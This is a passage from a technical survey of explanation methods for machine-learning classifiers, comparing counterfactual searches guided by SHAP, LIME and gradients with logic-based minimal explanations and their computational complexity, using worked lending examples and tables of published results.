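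The procedure does not minimize the change. It replaces all the selected features at once, even if one would be enough, and it can only use values that occur among the neighbours. A petal length between 1.4 and 3.0 might also have worked. In the loan example, debt is the only feature with a negative value for approval. Copying the debt of the approved person with D = 0.2 works but changes the debt by 0.8. Copying the debt of the approved person with the higher income has no effect, because the two debts are equal.

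Rathi's tests don't measure this either. They count the counterfactuals the program produced and calculate the share that already existed in the dataset. The share was between 14% and 34% for the flowers and at most about 2% for wines and mobile phones. Rathi treats a low share as a success, but a new combination of values can still be far from the original input. Rathi acknowledges that the closest counterfactual may require changes to features outside the selected set.

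*DisCERN* (Wiratunga, Wijekoon and colleagues, 2021) finds the nearest training case with a different decision, called the nearest unlike neighbour, and ranks the features by their LIME or SHAP values. It then replaces the applicant's values with the neighbour's, one at a time in that order, skipping any that are already equal, until the decision changes. This must happen eventually, because replacing every value turns the applicant into the neighbour.

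DisCERN can therefore find the option that removal missed. If the nearest unlike neighbour is the approved person with the higher income, only income differs, so the method proposes a higher income even though income has a negative score.

The main baselines were random order and DiCE, a widely used program that searches for several different counterfactuals by optimisation. The table gives the average number of features changed. Its SHAP values are those of the original case.

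| Dataset | Features | Random order | SHAP order | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moodle (student grades) | 95 | 21.6 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| Loan-2015 | 77 | 21.9 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Income | 15 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Credit | 15 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Alcohol | 5 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Ordering features by attribution helps a lot when there are many features and very little when there are few. On the Moodle data, which record how often students opened each learning resource, using a single ranking for all students took 12.3 changes. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from explaining each case individually. LIME did about as well as SHAP, and neither was consistently better.

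On Loan-2015, which method finds the smallest change depends on whether "smallest" refers to the number of features changed or the total size of the changes. DiCE changed far fewer features, but its changes were much larger, adding up to 2.01 per case when every continuous feature was rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Ordering features by the neighbour's SHAP values instead of the applicant's gave 5.5 changes per case, which added up to 0.39. Wiratunga and colleagues recommend their method for cases where features are hard to change by large amounts.

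Two later methods adapt the idea to other kinds of data. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) applies it to misclassified images. Its method replaces the image feature with the highest Shapley value by a similar one that supports the correct class, and repeats this until the prediction is right. *Adaptive Group-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Time-Series Rehabilitation Data* (2026) uses SHAP values to rank groups of body sensors and allows changes only in the top 80% of groups. The search then blends the recording with its nearest unlike neighbour:

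new value = (1 − M) × original value + M × neighbour's value

M has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each sensor channel and moment. Blending removes the overshoot caused by copying. Moving the loan applicant's debt from 1 towards the neighbour's 0.2 needs an M of just over 0.625, a change of just over 0.5.

### Using slopes to find the size of a change

SHAP values are a poor guide to how far to move a feature, because they depend on the feature's distance from the reference. In a linear model, the necessary change depends only on the feature's coefficient and the gap between the class scores. The gradient of that gap, which is also a contrastive attribution, does not depend on the reference.

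*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) uses this to explain a neural network that plans vehicle routes. The fact is the network's chosen action and the foil is the closest feasible alternative. For each input, the estimated change that would close the gap is

size of change = gap between the two scores / |slope of the gap|

In the loan example, review is ahead by 1. The slope of this gap is 2 for debt, −2 for income and 0 for history, so changing history will not help. The formula gives either a decrease of ½ in debt or an increase of ½ in income. These are exactly the two smallest single-feature changes, including the one that removal could not find.

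The estimate is exact only if the slope is constant between the original and changed inputs. Because it may otherwise be wrong, the method checks each candidate by running the model on the changed input. It returns the first change that succeeds, or the smallest one it tried if none does. The formula also gives no estimate where the function is flat, even if a larger change would alter the output.

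A full optimisation recalculates the slope at each step instead of using it only once. The search of Wachter and colleagues works this way. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) builds on it by adding terms for the number of changed features, similarity to real data, and variety within a set of counterfactuals. GradCFA also produces an attribution, but only as a by-product that doesn't guide the search. It averages the gradient of the model's output over all the steps of the search and takes the absolute value of that average as each feature's importance.

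On credit card applications, the extra aims made the counterfactuals larger. The distance in the table is averaged over features, and confidence is the model's probability for the desired class.

| Method | Distance | Share of features changed | Distance from real data | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DiCE | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| GradCFA | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

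The original method is the best of the three for finding a small change. GradCFA has the best average over all the measures, which is what Sanderson and colleagues set out to improve. A counterfactual just across the decision boundary has a confidence only slightly above one half, so some of the extra distance makes the decision clearer.

They also tested whether the by-product identifies features that the search needs. Prior default had the highest importance for credit approval. When they fixed it at its original value, the search failed within the allowed number of steps, and the probability of approval reached only 0.37. Fixing debt, the least important feature, left the probability at 0.77, almost the same as with every feature free. SHAP's top feature matched the by-product's on all three of their datasets. The scores need some caution when applied to individual users, because the search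 starts from random values instead of the person's own, so part of the average describes inputs unlike theirs. Taking the absolute value also removes the direction of the effect.

### Rewriting text

Text needs a different approach to replacement values because deleting a word often leaves an ungrammatical sentence, and there is no average word to put in its place. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) uses gradients to choose which words to replace and a second language model, the editor, to write the replacements.

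In one reading test, the question is how Ann and her children will travel, and the model answers "by train". The foil is "on foot". The passage describes meeting Ann at the train station. MiCE changes this to meeting her at her home, on foot, and the model's answer changes to "on foot".

MiCE first trains the editor by masking the words with the largest gradients for a given label and teaching it to fill the gaps from the remaining text and the label. To explain a prediction, MiCE masks the most important words of the input, gives the editor the foil as the label, and generates 15 versions. It uses a binary search over the share of masked words, from 0% to 55%, to find the smallest share that changes the prediction. If no version changes the prediction, MiCE repeats the process on the three most promising ones, for up to three rounds.

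To test whether the gradients help, Ross and colleagues trained another editor on randomly masked words. The table shows the average edit size as a share of the text's length, with the success rate in brackets.

| Words masked in training | Film reviews | Newsgroup topics | Reading tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest gradients | 17.3% (100%) | 26.1% (99.2%) | 33.1% (91.5%) |
| random | 25.7% (100%) | 37.8% (96.8%) | 44.0% (79.9%) |

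Using gradients to choose which words to mask made the edits about a quarter to a third smaller, but giving the editor the target label had a larger effect. Without labels in either stage, the average edit to a film review grew from 17.3% to 36.9%, even with gradient masking. Gradients help locate the words to change, but the foil is at least as useful for choosing their replacements.

Some edits were very small. In one positive review, changing the final rating from 7/10 to 4/10 made the classifier call it negative, although the rest of the text was full of praise. Ratings were among the words that MiCE changed unusually often in its small edits, which suggests that the classifier relied on them and sometimes ignored the review itself.

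Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with people's edits for 76 film reviews. The edits were similar in size, at 17.9% for MiCE and 14.9% for people, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. A prediction can evidently have several quite different small counterfactuals. Ross and colleagues also acknowledge that their edits may not be irreducible, since part of an edit might have been enough. Checking every part would further slow a method that already took about 15 seconds to make a single edit to a film review.

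### Ruling out changes that cannot work

A search can also use attributions to skip combinations of changes that cannot work. *P²CE* (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) gives each feature a grid of possible values and searches through the combinations. With ten values for each of d features there are 10ᵈ combinations, so the search has to discard most of them without running the model. At each point it has fixed some features and left others open, and it needs the highest score that changes to the open features could still produce. If that score is below the threshold, the search can discard the whole branch.

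SHAP gives an estimate because its values add up to the score. The method takes the current score, subtracts the attributions of the open features, and adds the highest attribution that each of them reaches anywhere in a large dataset:

highest reachable score ≈ f(x) − Σ φᵢ(x) + Σ (highest φᵢ in the data)

Both sums run over the open features. If the user allows only k more changes, the sums include only the k open features with the highest possible attributions.

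The approve score minus the review score is −1 for the loan applicant and has to rise above 0. Income contributes 1, debt −2 and history 0. If only history can change, the highest reachable difference is −1 − 0 + 0 = −1, so the search can skip every value of history. If only income can change and the highest income in the data is 2, income's attribution can reach 4. The estimate is then −1 − 1 + 4 = 2, so this branch is worth exploring. Income stays in the search even though it already favours approval, because its attribution could still grow.

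For a linear model, the estimate is exact if the highest values in the data are also the highest possible ones. In other models, changing income can alter the attribution of debt even if debt stays the same, and the formula leaves out this shift. De Oliveira and colleagues argue that the shift is small because the search changes only a few features, and they cite a result that similar inputs have similar SHAP values with high probability. But if the estimate is too low, the search can discard a branch that contains a valid counterfactual.

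P²CE can also use several measures of "smallest" at once. The main test used three: the average change, the largest single change and the number of features changed. P²CE searched for every counterfactual that no other one beats on all three measures, known as the Pareto-optimal set. The test compared it with MAPOCAM, an earlier search that finds the complete set on its grid. In the table, "quality" measures how good the available trade-offs are, from 0 to 1.

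| Dataset and model | MAPOCAM, time | P²CE, time | MAPOCAM, quality | P²CE, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, neural network | 49.6 s | 9.3 s | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Taiwan credit, neural network | 118.5 s | 0.8 s | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Adult income, neural network | 6.2 s | 2.3 s | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| German Credit, trees | 2.2 s | 0.9 s | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Taiwan credit, trees | 8.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.65 | 0.64 |
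| Adult income, trees | 0.9 s | 0.9 s | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The savings are largest for neural networks, where MAPOCAM cannot estimate the highest reachable score. MAPOCAM can calculate that score exactly for tree models, but P²CE is still faster on two of the three datasets. Some of the lost quality comes from errors in the SHAP estimates, and some from a filter that rejects unusual combinations of values, so the figures don't show how many good counterfactuals the pruning itself missed. DiCE was faster than P²CE in most of these tests, but its quality was only between 0.24 and 0.41.

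For one person in the Adult data, who worked 30 hours a week and whom the model did not predict to have a high income, P²CE found three options. All three included being married. The first added working 52 hours a week, the second added having a degree, and the third added working 36 hours a week and having a capital gain of 7,520. The first two options change fewer features, while the third avoids both the long hours and the degree.

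## Exact minimal explanations and what they cost to compute

Attribution-guided searches are usually fast, but they can return a larger change than necessary. Other methods translate the model into logical formulas and give them to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. The resulting explanations are guaranteed to be minimal. The computation required depends on the type of model and the exact question.

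### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define two kinds of explanation for a single decision. An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees the decision as long as they keep their values, whatever the other features do, and that loses this guarantee if any member drops out. It is therefore an irreducible sufficient set. A contrastive explanation is an irreducible set of features whose change can alter the decision while all the others stay the same. (This is a narrower use of "contrastive" than in the earlier sections, because the alternative is simply any other decision.)

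Suppose a lender approves people who have a regular income and who also either own a home or have both a guarantor and savings. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule is

F = x₁ AND (x₂ OR (x₃ AND x₄))

where x₁ is income, x₂ home, x₃ guarantor and x₄ savings. One applicant has all four, so the lender approves.

There are two abductive explanations, {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. Income and a home guarantee approval even without a guarantor or savings, and income, a guarantor and savings guarantee it even without a home. Both sets are minimal, despite their different sizes, because removing any feature from either one breaks its guarantee. The contrastive explanations are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Losing the income is enough for a rejection, but losing the home leads to one only if the guarantor or the savings are lost too.

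### Hitting sets

A hitting set for a family of sets contains at least one element from each of them. To hit {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, a set must contain 1 and either 2 or both 3 and 4. The irreducible hitting sets are therefore {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, which are the abductive explanations. Conversely, a set hits both {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4} if it contains 1, or if it contains 2 and either 3 or 4. The irreducible hitting sets are then {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, which are the three contrastive explanations.

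Ignatiev and colleagues prove that this always holds, using a theorem from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. If a set S shares no feature with some contrastive explanation C, then changing the features in C can alter the decision while S stays fixed, so S doesn't guarantee the decision. Conversely, if S doesn't guarantee the decision, some change outside S alters it, and the changed features include a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with S. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. This means that a feature whose change alone can alter the decision, like income here, belongs to every abductive explanation.

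An algorithm can use this to find both families together. It proposes an irreducible hitting set for the contrastive explanations found so far, and the solver checks whether that set guarantees the decision. If it does, it is an abductive explanation. If not, the solver returns a counterexample, which the algorithm reduces to a new contrastive explanation. In the lending example, a run could go like this:

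| Proposed set | Guarantees approval? | Explanation found |
|---|---|---|
| empty set | no | contrastive {1} |
| {1} | no | contrastive {2, 3} |
| {1, 2} | yes | abductive {1, 2} |
| {1, 3} | no | contrastive {2, 4} |
| {1, 3, 4} | yes | abductive {1, 3, 4} |

No new hitting set remains, so the search is complete. Every proposal produces an explanation, and the algorithm doesn't have to check all 16 subsets, though it needs further solver calls to reduce the counterexamples.

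With known algorithms, the number of solver calls needed to find one contrastive explanation grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while finding one abductive explanation can take about one call per feature. Ignatiev and colleagues knew of no way to list all the abductive explanations without also finding contrastive ones.

They tested the algorithm on XGBoost models with 50 trees per class, each at most three levels deep. The table gives averages per decision, except in the last column.

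| Dataset | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations | Solver calls | Time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 9.4 | 11.9 | 88 | 1.4 s | 13.1 s |
| Lending | 1.8 | 2.0 | 16 | 0.1 s | 0.8 s |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 21.1 | 157 | 1.0 s | 8.9 s |
| Compas (reoffending) | 2.5 | 4.6 | 27 | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| German credit | 59.2 | 66.8 | 748 | 16.9 s | 193.0 s |
| Spam | 8.1 | 10.6 | 75 | 2.9 s | 23.1 s |

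A complete list is therefore feasible to compute for models of this size, though few people would want to read 126 explanations of one credit decision. The contrastive explanations were shorter, with average lengths of 1.4 to 3.6 features across the datasets, compared with 1.9 to 7.5 for the abductive ones.

Ignatiev and colleagues also compared contrastive explanations with SHAP on images of handwritten digits. For each of 100 images, they collected the pixels in the 100 smallest contrastive explanations and the same number of pixels with the largest SHAP values. The two sets shared 40% of their pixels for a model that distinguishes real digits from computer-generated ones, and 60% for a model that distinguishes 3s from 5s. Chance would give less than 10%, so the two methods clearly pick up some of the same information, but neither can replace the other. SHAP had also marked pixels at the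 edge of the image as important, which was puzzling until the contrastive explanations showed that changing just one of them could reverse the decision. The image generator sometimes left grey pixels there, and the model had learned to detect them.

With more than two classes, the duality is limited because it concerns any change of decision, not a change to a particular foil. In the earlier example with three decisions, each feature alone can move the applicant out of review, so the only abductive explanation for review contains all three features. If the foil is approval, only income or debt can produce it on its own. Holding those two fixed rules out approval but doesn't guarantee review, since a bad enough account history would lead to rejection. The solver can still find a contrastive explanation for a chosen foil by letting every feature vary, then returning features to their original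 values one by one as long as the foil remains reachable.

### The cost of the smallest change

Each solver call can itself be slow. Complexity theory describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, and a problem is called easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. For an NP-complete problem, checking a proposed solution is easy, but no algorithm can find one in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. For Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems, even checking a proposed solution is generally hard. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP-complete problem, which researchers widely believe is harder still.

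Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, apply these classes to models with yes-or-no features. They ask for the fewest features that must change to alter the decision, which form a contrastive explanation of minimum size.

For a linear model with a threshold, a minimal explanation can be found by sorting the features by importance. A feature's importance is how far the score moves towards the threshold when that feature switches. Switching the most important feature first, then the next, until the decision changes uses the fewest switches.

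SHAP values can give a different order, even in this simple case. Suppose an applicant has features 1 and 2, which add 3 and 2 to the score, and is 2.5 above the threshold. Losing feature 1 is enough to change the decision, but losing feature 2 is not. If 90% of the applicants in the background dataset have feature 1 and 50% have feature 2, the SHAP values are 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and 2 × 0.5 = 1. A search in SHAP order would start with feature 2 and end up changing both. The two orders agree if the reference is the exact opposite of the input.

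The smallest number of switches that changes the decision is also easy to compute for a single decision tree. The algorithm works up from the leaves and records, at each branching point, the fewest switches needed to reach a different decision from there. The number recorded at the top of the tree is the minimum.

For neural networks, the same problem is NP-complete. The proof uses vertex cover, the problem of finding the fewest nodes in a graph that together touch every edge. A network can test whether a selection of nodes touches every edge. The smallest change to an empty selection that alters the network's decision is to add the nodes of a smallest vertex cover, so a fast way to find smallest changes would also solve vertex cover. In a more refined analysis, Barceló and colleagues show that the problem is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, provided that a further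 unproved assumption about complexity classes holds and the precision of the weights is limited.

Smallest sufficient sets are harder to find than smallest changes. The problem is still easy for linear models, but it is NP-complete for a single tree and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for networks. For a tree, the problem is hard only because the set must have the fewest features possible. An irreducible sufficient set for a tree can be found with one easy check per feature, by releasing each feature in turn and fixing it again if the decision no longer holds for all its values. In the lending example, trying the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives {1, 3, 4}, while the reverse order gives the smaller set {1, 2}.

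Most tree models in practice combine many trees. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, show that finding the smallest change is then NP-complete and finding the smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even if every tree has only a small, fixed size. A developer who wants exact explanations should therefore use fewer trees rather than smaller ones, because several kinds of explanation can again take polynomial time when the number of trees is small. With linear models, however, combining just two by a vote already makes the problems hard.

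### The cost of exact Shapley values

The Shapley formula involves 2ⁿ subsets, but an algorithm doesn't necessarily need to visit them all. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that when features are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's expected score, up to polynomial extra work.

In one direction this follows from the summation property, since f(x) minus the sum of the SHAP values is the expected score. For the other direction, take a positive number z and draw a random input in which each feature keeps its actual value with probability z/(1 + z) and otherwise takes a random one. The probability that S is exactly the set of features that keep their values is z^|S| / (1 + z)ⁿ. The expected score E(z) of such an input therefore satisfies

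(1 + z)ⁿ E(z) = V₀ + V₁z + … + Vₙzⁿ

where Vₖ is the sum of the payoffs v(S) over all sets of k features. Computing E(z) for n + 1 different values of z gives enough linear equations to find every Vₖ.

As a check, consider a model that outputs 1 only if two yes-or-no features are both 1, and suppose each is 1 half of the time. For an applicant who has both, the left-hand side is (½ + z)² = ¼ + z + z². So V₀ is ¼, V₁ is 1 (two single features with a payoff of ½ each), and V₂ is 1. The Shapley formula gives sets of equal size the same weight, so the algorithm can use these sums instead of the individual payoffs. To get one feature's Shapley value, it computes the sums for the remaining features twice, once with that feature held at its actual value and once with it random.

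Expected scores are easy to compute for linear models, single trees and sums of trees, so exact SHAP values are too. Logistic regression is an exception because it converts a linear score into a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that the expected probability is #P-hard to compute, even if every combination of yes-or-no features is equally likely. A lender can avoid the problem by explaining the score itself, which is the logarithm of the odds. If the question is contrastive, the score is also better to explain than the probability, as with the softmax probabilities earlier.

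Real features are rarely independent, so the choice between conditional and unconditional averages affects how hard SHAP values are to compute as well as what they mean. With conditional averages taken from a dataset, computing SHAP values is #P-hard even for a model that simply outputs one of its features. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) compare conditional averages with unconditional averages and with a single reference. For linear scores, single trees and sums of trees, the computation takes polynomial time with unconditional averages or a single reference, but is NP-hard with conditional averages. This is another practical argument for unconditional averages, in addition to the causal one.

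For trees that vote on a class, all three versions are hard. The proof for a single reference starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values for variables that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause is satisfied if any of its three conditions holds. Marzouk and colleagues build one tree for each of the m clauses, which votes yes only if its clause is true and an additional feature equals 1. They then add m − 1 trees that always vote no, so a majority for yes requires every clause to be true. The additional feature has a Shapley value above zero exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause, so even deciding whether a Shapley value is positive is NP-hard.

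Exact SHAP values are also hard to compute for several common types of neural network, again with only one reference. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) shows an exception for binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. If their width and connection density stay within fixed limits, computing SHAP values is tractable however large the network is.

### When attributions save work

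The table combines these results. The results in the Shapley column assume independent features or, for linear scores, trees and sums of trees, unconditional averages over a dataset.

| Model | Fewest features to change | Smallest sufficient set | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear with a threshold | easy | easy | easy for the score, #P-hard for the decision |
| single tree | easy | NP-complete | easy |
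| many trees | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | easy for a summed score, hard for a vote |
| neural network | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | hard |

For linear models and single trees, the smallest change is easy to find directly, so there is no reason to use attributions to find it. With a linear model, explaining the decision instead of the score would even replace an easy problem with a very hard one.

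Attributions save the most work with sums of trees, such as XGBoost models, because exact Shapley values of the score take polynomial time to compute, while finding the smallest change is NP-complete. This also means that no polynomial-time procedure can always turn those Shapley values into the smallest change unless P = NP, since computing the values and then applying the procedure would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. A search guided by SHAP may often find a small change, but always finding the smallest one would sometimes take much more work.

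Exact Shapley values are themselves hard to compute for neural networks, so using them does not reduce the computation needed. Only approximate attributions, such as gradients or SHAP values estimated from a sample, can reduce it, and their errors add to those of the search.

All of this concerns the worst case, and it rules out polynomial time without saying how slow the best algorithm must be.

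### Comparing reasons for the fact and the foil

A contrastive explanation in the logical sense lists features to change, but it doesn't put the reasons for the two outcomes side by side, as Lipton's Difference Condition requires. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) builds a logical framework around that condition. The answer to "Why P but not Q?" has three parts: a formula that is true of the actual case, a formula for the alternative, and a context that both share. The first formula and the context together must guarantee P without Q, and the second formula and the context must guarantee Q without P. The total length must be as small as possible, with ties broken in favor of the longest context.

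Their example is a bird that one rule classifies as a pelican because it has a pouch under its beak. A seagull, according to another rule, has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. This bird is large and white, with webbed feet and no grey wing. The framework can answer in two ways:

- The smallest change that would make it a seagull is to remove the pouch and make it small.
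- The shortest pair of reasons is that it is a pelican because it has a pouch, and would be a seagull if it had no pouch, were small and had a grey wing.

The second answer changes an additional feature, the wing, because "grey wing" is shorter than "white body and webbed feet". A short comparison of reasons therefore does not always describe a small change. If the foil is "not P", the first version gives a contrastive explanation with the fewest possible features.

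Geibinger and colleagues prove that most of their problems are Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so the side-by-side comparison is probably harder than finding the smallest change alone. They tried it on three decision trees with a depth of 3 or 4 and report no run times. For one iris flower, the explanation was that it belongs to the species versicolor because its petals are between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long and at most 1.65 cm wide, and that wider petals would have made it a virginica. (Their text says longer petals, but the formulas they computed change the width.)

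### Counterfactuals that state what must stay the same

A contrastive explanation also leaves out information a person would need to act on it. It lists the features to change but not their new values, and it assumes that all other features stay fixed, although some of them may not matter.

One way to fill the gap is to use the theory of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, in which "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in all the closest situations where A is. For a classifier, this means listing every input that gets a different decision by changing the fewest features, and there can be exponentially many. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) therefore proposes a more limited form, which consists of the features to change, an example that gives their new values, and the features that must keep their present values. The remaining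 features can vary without affecting the new decision.

Consider an applicant to the lender above who has a regular income and savings but no home and no guarantor. The lender rejects the application. Home and guarantor are each a contrastive explanation, and they lead to different advice:

| Change | Keep | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| get a home | income | guarantor, savings |
| find a guarantor | income, savings | home |

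An ordinary counterfactual shows only that a guarantor would have led to approval. The formal version also shows that an applicant who found a guarantor but spent the savings in the meantime would still be rejected.

The computation reuses the two older kinds of explanation. The solver first finds a contrastive explanation and an example of the changed input, then finds an abductive explanation for the new decision on that example. This abductive explanation always contains all the changed features. If it left one out, that feature could return to its original value without affecting the new decision, so the change would not be irreducible. The other features in the abductive explanation are the ones to keep unchanged. The method needs no distance function, and the number of solver calls grows only linearly with the number of features.

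Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva tested it on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features, on a laptop, with a limit of five minutes per explanation. Every run finished, and for XGBoost models the mean time was 2.1 seconds and the median 0.5. Listing all the closest alternatives for the same models did not finish in 428 cases, and one completed list had 17,697 entries. The next table compares the formal method with programs that return a single changed input. One of these, Growing Spheres, samples inputs in wider and wider shells around the original. The fourth column gives the share of cases in which the formal method changed no more features than the other program.

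| Model | Method | Features changed, mean | Formal method changed no more | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | formal | 2.0 | – | 2.1 s |
| XGBoost | DiCE | 2.3 | 87% | 0.5 s |
| XGBoost | Growing Spheres | 3.5 | 95% | 5.5 s |
| XGBoost | Wachter and colleagues | 20.6 | 100% | 41.1 s |
| neural network | formal | 2.1 | – | 0.3 s |
| neural network | DiCE | 2.1 | 80% | 0.4 s |
| neural network | Growing Spheres | 9.8 | 97% | 27.6 s |
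| neural network | Wachter and colleagues | 20.1 | 99.7% | 4.2 s |

The guarantee usually requires no additional changes, and the median formal counterfactual changes only one feature. Counting changes puts the method of Wachter and colleagues at a disadvantage, because it minimises the total size of the changes instead. The version in this test also aimed for a probability of 1 for the new class, which can require going well past the decision boundary. But the formal method, in its basic form, doesn't try to keep the change to each feature small, so a single change could be very large.

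How much the guarantee covers depends on the model. On average, 58% of the features were free to vary for XGBoost and 17% for the neural networks. In 22% of the neural network cases, no feature was free, so the explanation covered just one input. Choosing an example further from the decision boundary raised the neural networks' average to 22% and reduced the share of cases with no free features to 12%, and took only about 4 milliseconds more.

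One can also compute an abductive explanation for a changed input found by another program. For inputs that DiCE generated on XGBoost models, this explanation left out at least one changed feature in 23% of cases, which means that changing that feature was unnecessary. With the method of Wachter and colleagues, this happened in 99% of cases.

These run times are encouraging for problems that are hard in the worst case, but the neural networks had at most 1,121 parameters, far fewer than most networks in use. The test also did not include a search guided by SHAP or LIME, so it is still unclear whether such a search would find equally small changes faster on these models.

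## Important, necessary and sufficient features

Searching features in order of score works well only if the features with high scores are the ones that can change the decision, and often they are not. Suppose one lender approves applicants who have both a regular income and a home, while another approves those who have at least one of the two. If x₁ = 1 means the applicant has a regular income and x₂ = 1 means they have a home, the first rule is x₁ AND x₂ and the second is x₁ OR x₂. Both lenders approve an applicant who has both. The table shows the marginal contributions when the reference is a person with neither.

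| Order of arrival | AND: income | AND: home | OR: income | OR: home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income, then home | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| home, then income | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| average (Shapley value) | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

All four Shapley values are ½, but the first lender would reject this applicant if either the income or the home were missing, while the second would still approve. Under AND, the feature added last accounts for the whole change in the output, and under OR, the feature added first does. Averaging over both orders gives each feature ½ under either rule, so the Shapley values don't distinguish the two lenders.

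### But-for causes, actual causes and sufficiency

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) uses Halpern and Pearl's theory of causes to describe such differences. A feature's value is a but-for cause of a decision, and the feature is necessary, if changing that value alone changes the decision. An actual cause only has to make a difference for some values of the other features, which need not be their real ones. (The informal definition in Miller's survey doesn't let the other features vary, so it describes but-for causes.) A feature is sufficient if its value guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take.

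| Rule | Income is an actual cause | Income is necessary | Income is sufficient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | yes | yes | no | ½ |
| OR | yes | no | yes | ½ |

Under OR, income is an actual cause because it would settle the matter for an applicant without a home.

Few features of a real model are strictly necessary or sufficient, so Mothilal and colleagues treat both properties as matters of degree. A feature's degree of necessity is how often changing it alone changes the decision. Its degree of sufficiency is how often the decision stays the same when the feature is held fixed and the others vary. They argue that counterfactual methods address necessity, while LIME and SHAP address sufficiency.

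The two lenders are counterexamples to the claim about SHAP. Suppose half of all people have an income and half have a home, independently. Income then has a sufficiency of ½ under AND and 1 under OR, but its Shapley value against the person with neither is the same under both. If the background dataset contains all four combinations equally often, the SHAP value of income is 3/8 under AND and 1/8 under OR, so it is lower where income is sufficient. Mothilal and colleagues note that SHAP also involves a comparison with a base value, but the claim fails even with that comparison, because the average approval rate is ¼ under AND and ¾ under OR, and having an income raises it by ¼ in both cases.

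With two features, the formula shows what SHAP measures instead:

φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ]

The first bracket is the gain from income alone, which is a kind of sufficiency. The second is the loss if only income is missing, which is a kind of necessity. Under AND the sum is ½ × ¼ + ½ × ½ = 3/8, and under OR it is ½ × ¼ + ½ × 0 = 1/8. With n features, each of these two terms has weight 1/n, and the remaining weight goes to sets of intermediate size. A Shapley value therefore mixes necessity and sufficiency, and we can't tell from the total alone how much of each it contains.

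### Can the top-ranked features change the decision?

Mothilal and colleagues tested how much this matters on the Adult income, German Credit and LendingClub datasets. For 200 test cases from each, they ranked the features with LIME and SHAP. They then ran two counterfactual searches, DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues, restricting which features could change. If a search finds a counterfactual when it may change only one feature, that feature is necessary to some degree.

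On German Credit, changing any one of the three top-ranked features alone produced at most 50% of the requested counterfactuals, and often less than 30%. Changing the features outside the top three produced almost 100%. Adult showed a similar but weaker pattern. LendingClub was different because its data include a loan grade that the company assigns, which LIME ranked first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature on LendingClub was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual.

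However, the comparison is uneven because it sets one feature against many. German Credit has 20 features, so "the rest" means 17 changing together. In a supplementary test, Mothilal and colleagues let all of the top three change at once. The success rate rose but stayed below 100% when they requested more than one counterfactual per case. This test still set three features against 17, and comparing the top three with three features picked at random would have been more informative. Requesting up to eight different counterfactuals also puts single features at a disadvantage, since a yes-or-no feature can change to only one other value.

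Within the top three, higher-ranked features generally produced more counterfactuals than lower-ranked ones. The only exception was LIME's second feature on Adult. In a larger test, on a model that predicts hospital admissions from 222 features, SHAP's top three stayed in the expected order, but LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as its first or second. In about 26% of cases, LIME's third feature was the severity rating that a nurse assigns on arrival.

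The choice of reference also weakened SHAP in these tests. To save computing time, the background was a single artificial case with every feature at its median, while the searches could use any value. In a small example, a model outputs yes if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, both features are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and the input is (1, 1). Reducing x₂ to 0.49 changes the decision, so x₂ is necessary. But setting x₂ to its median of 0.5 keeps the output at yes, and its SHAP value is 0. With the whole training set as the background, its SHAP value is 0.28.

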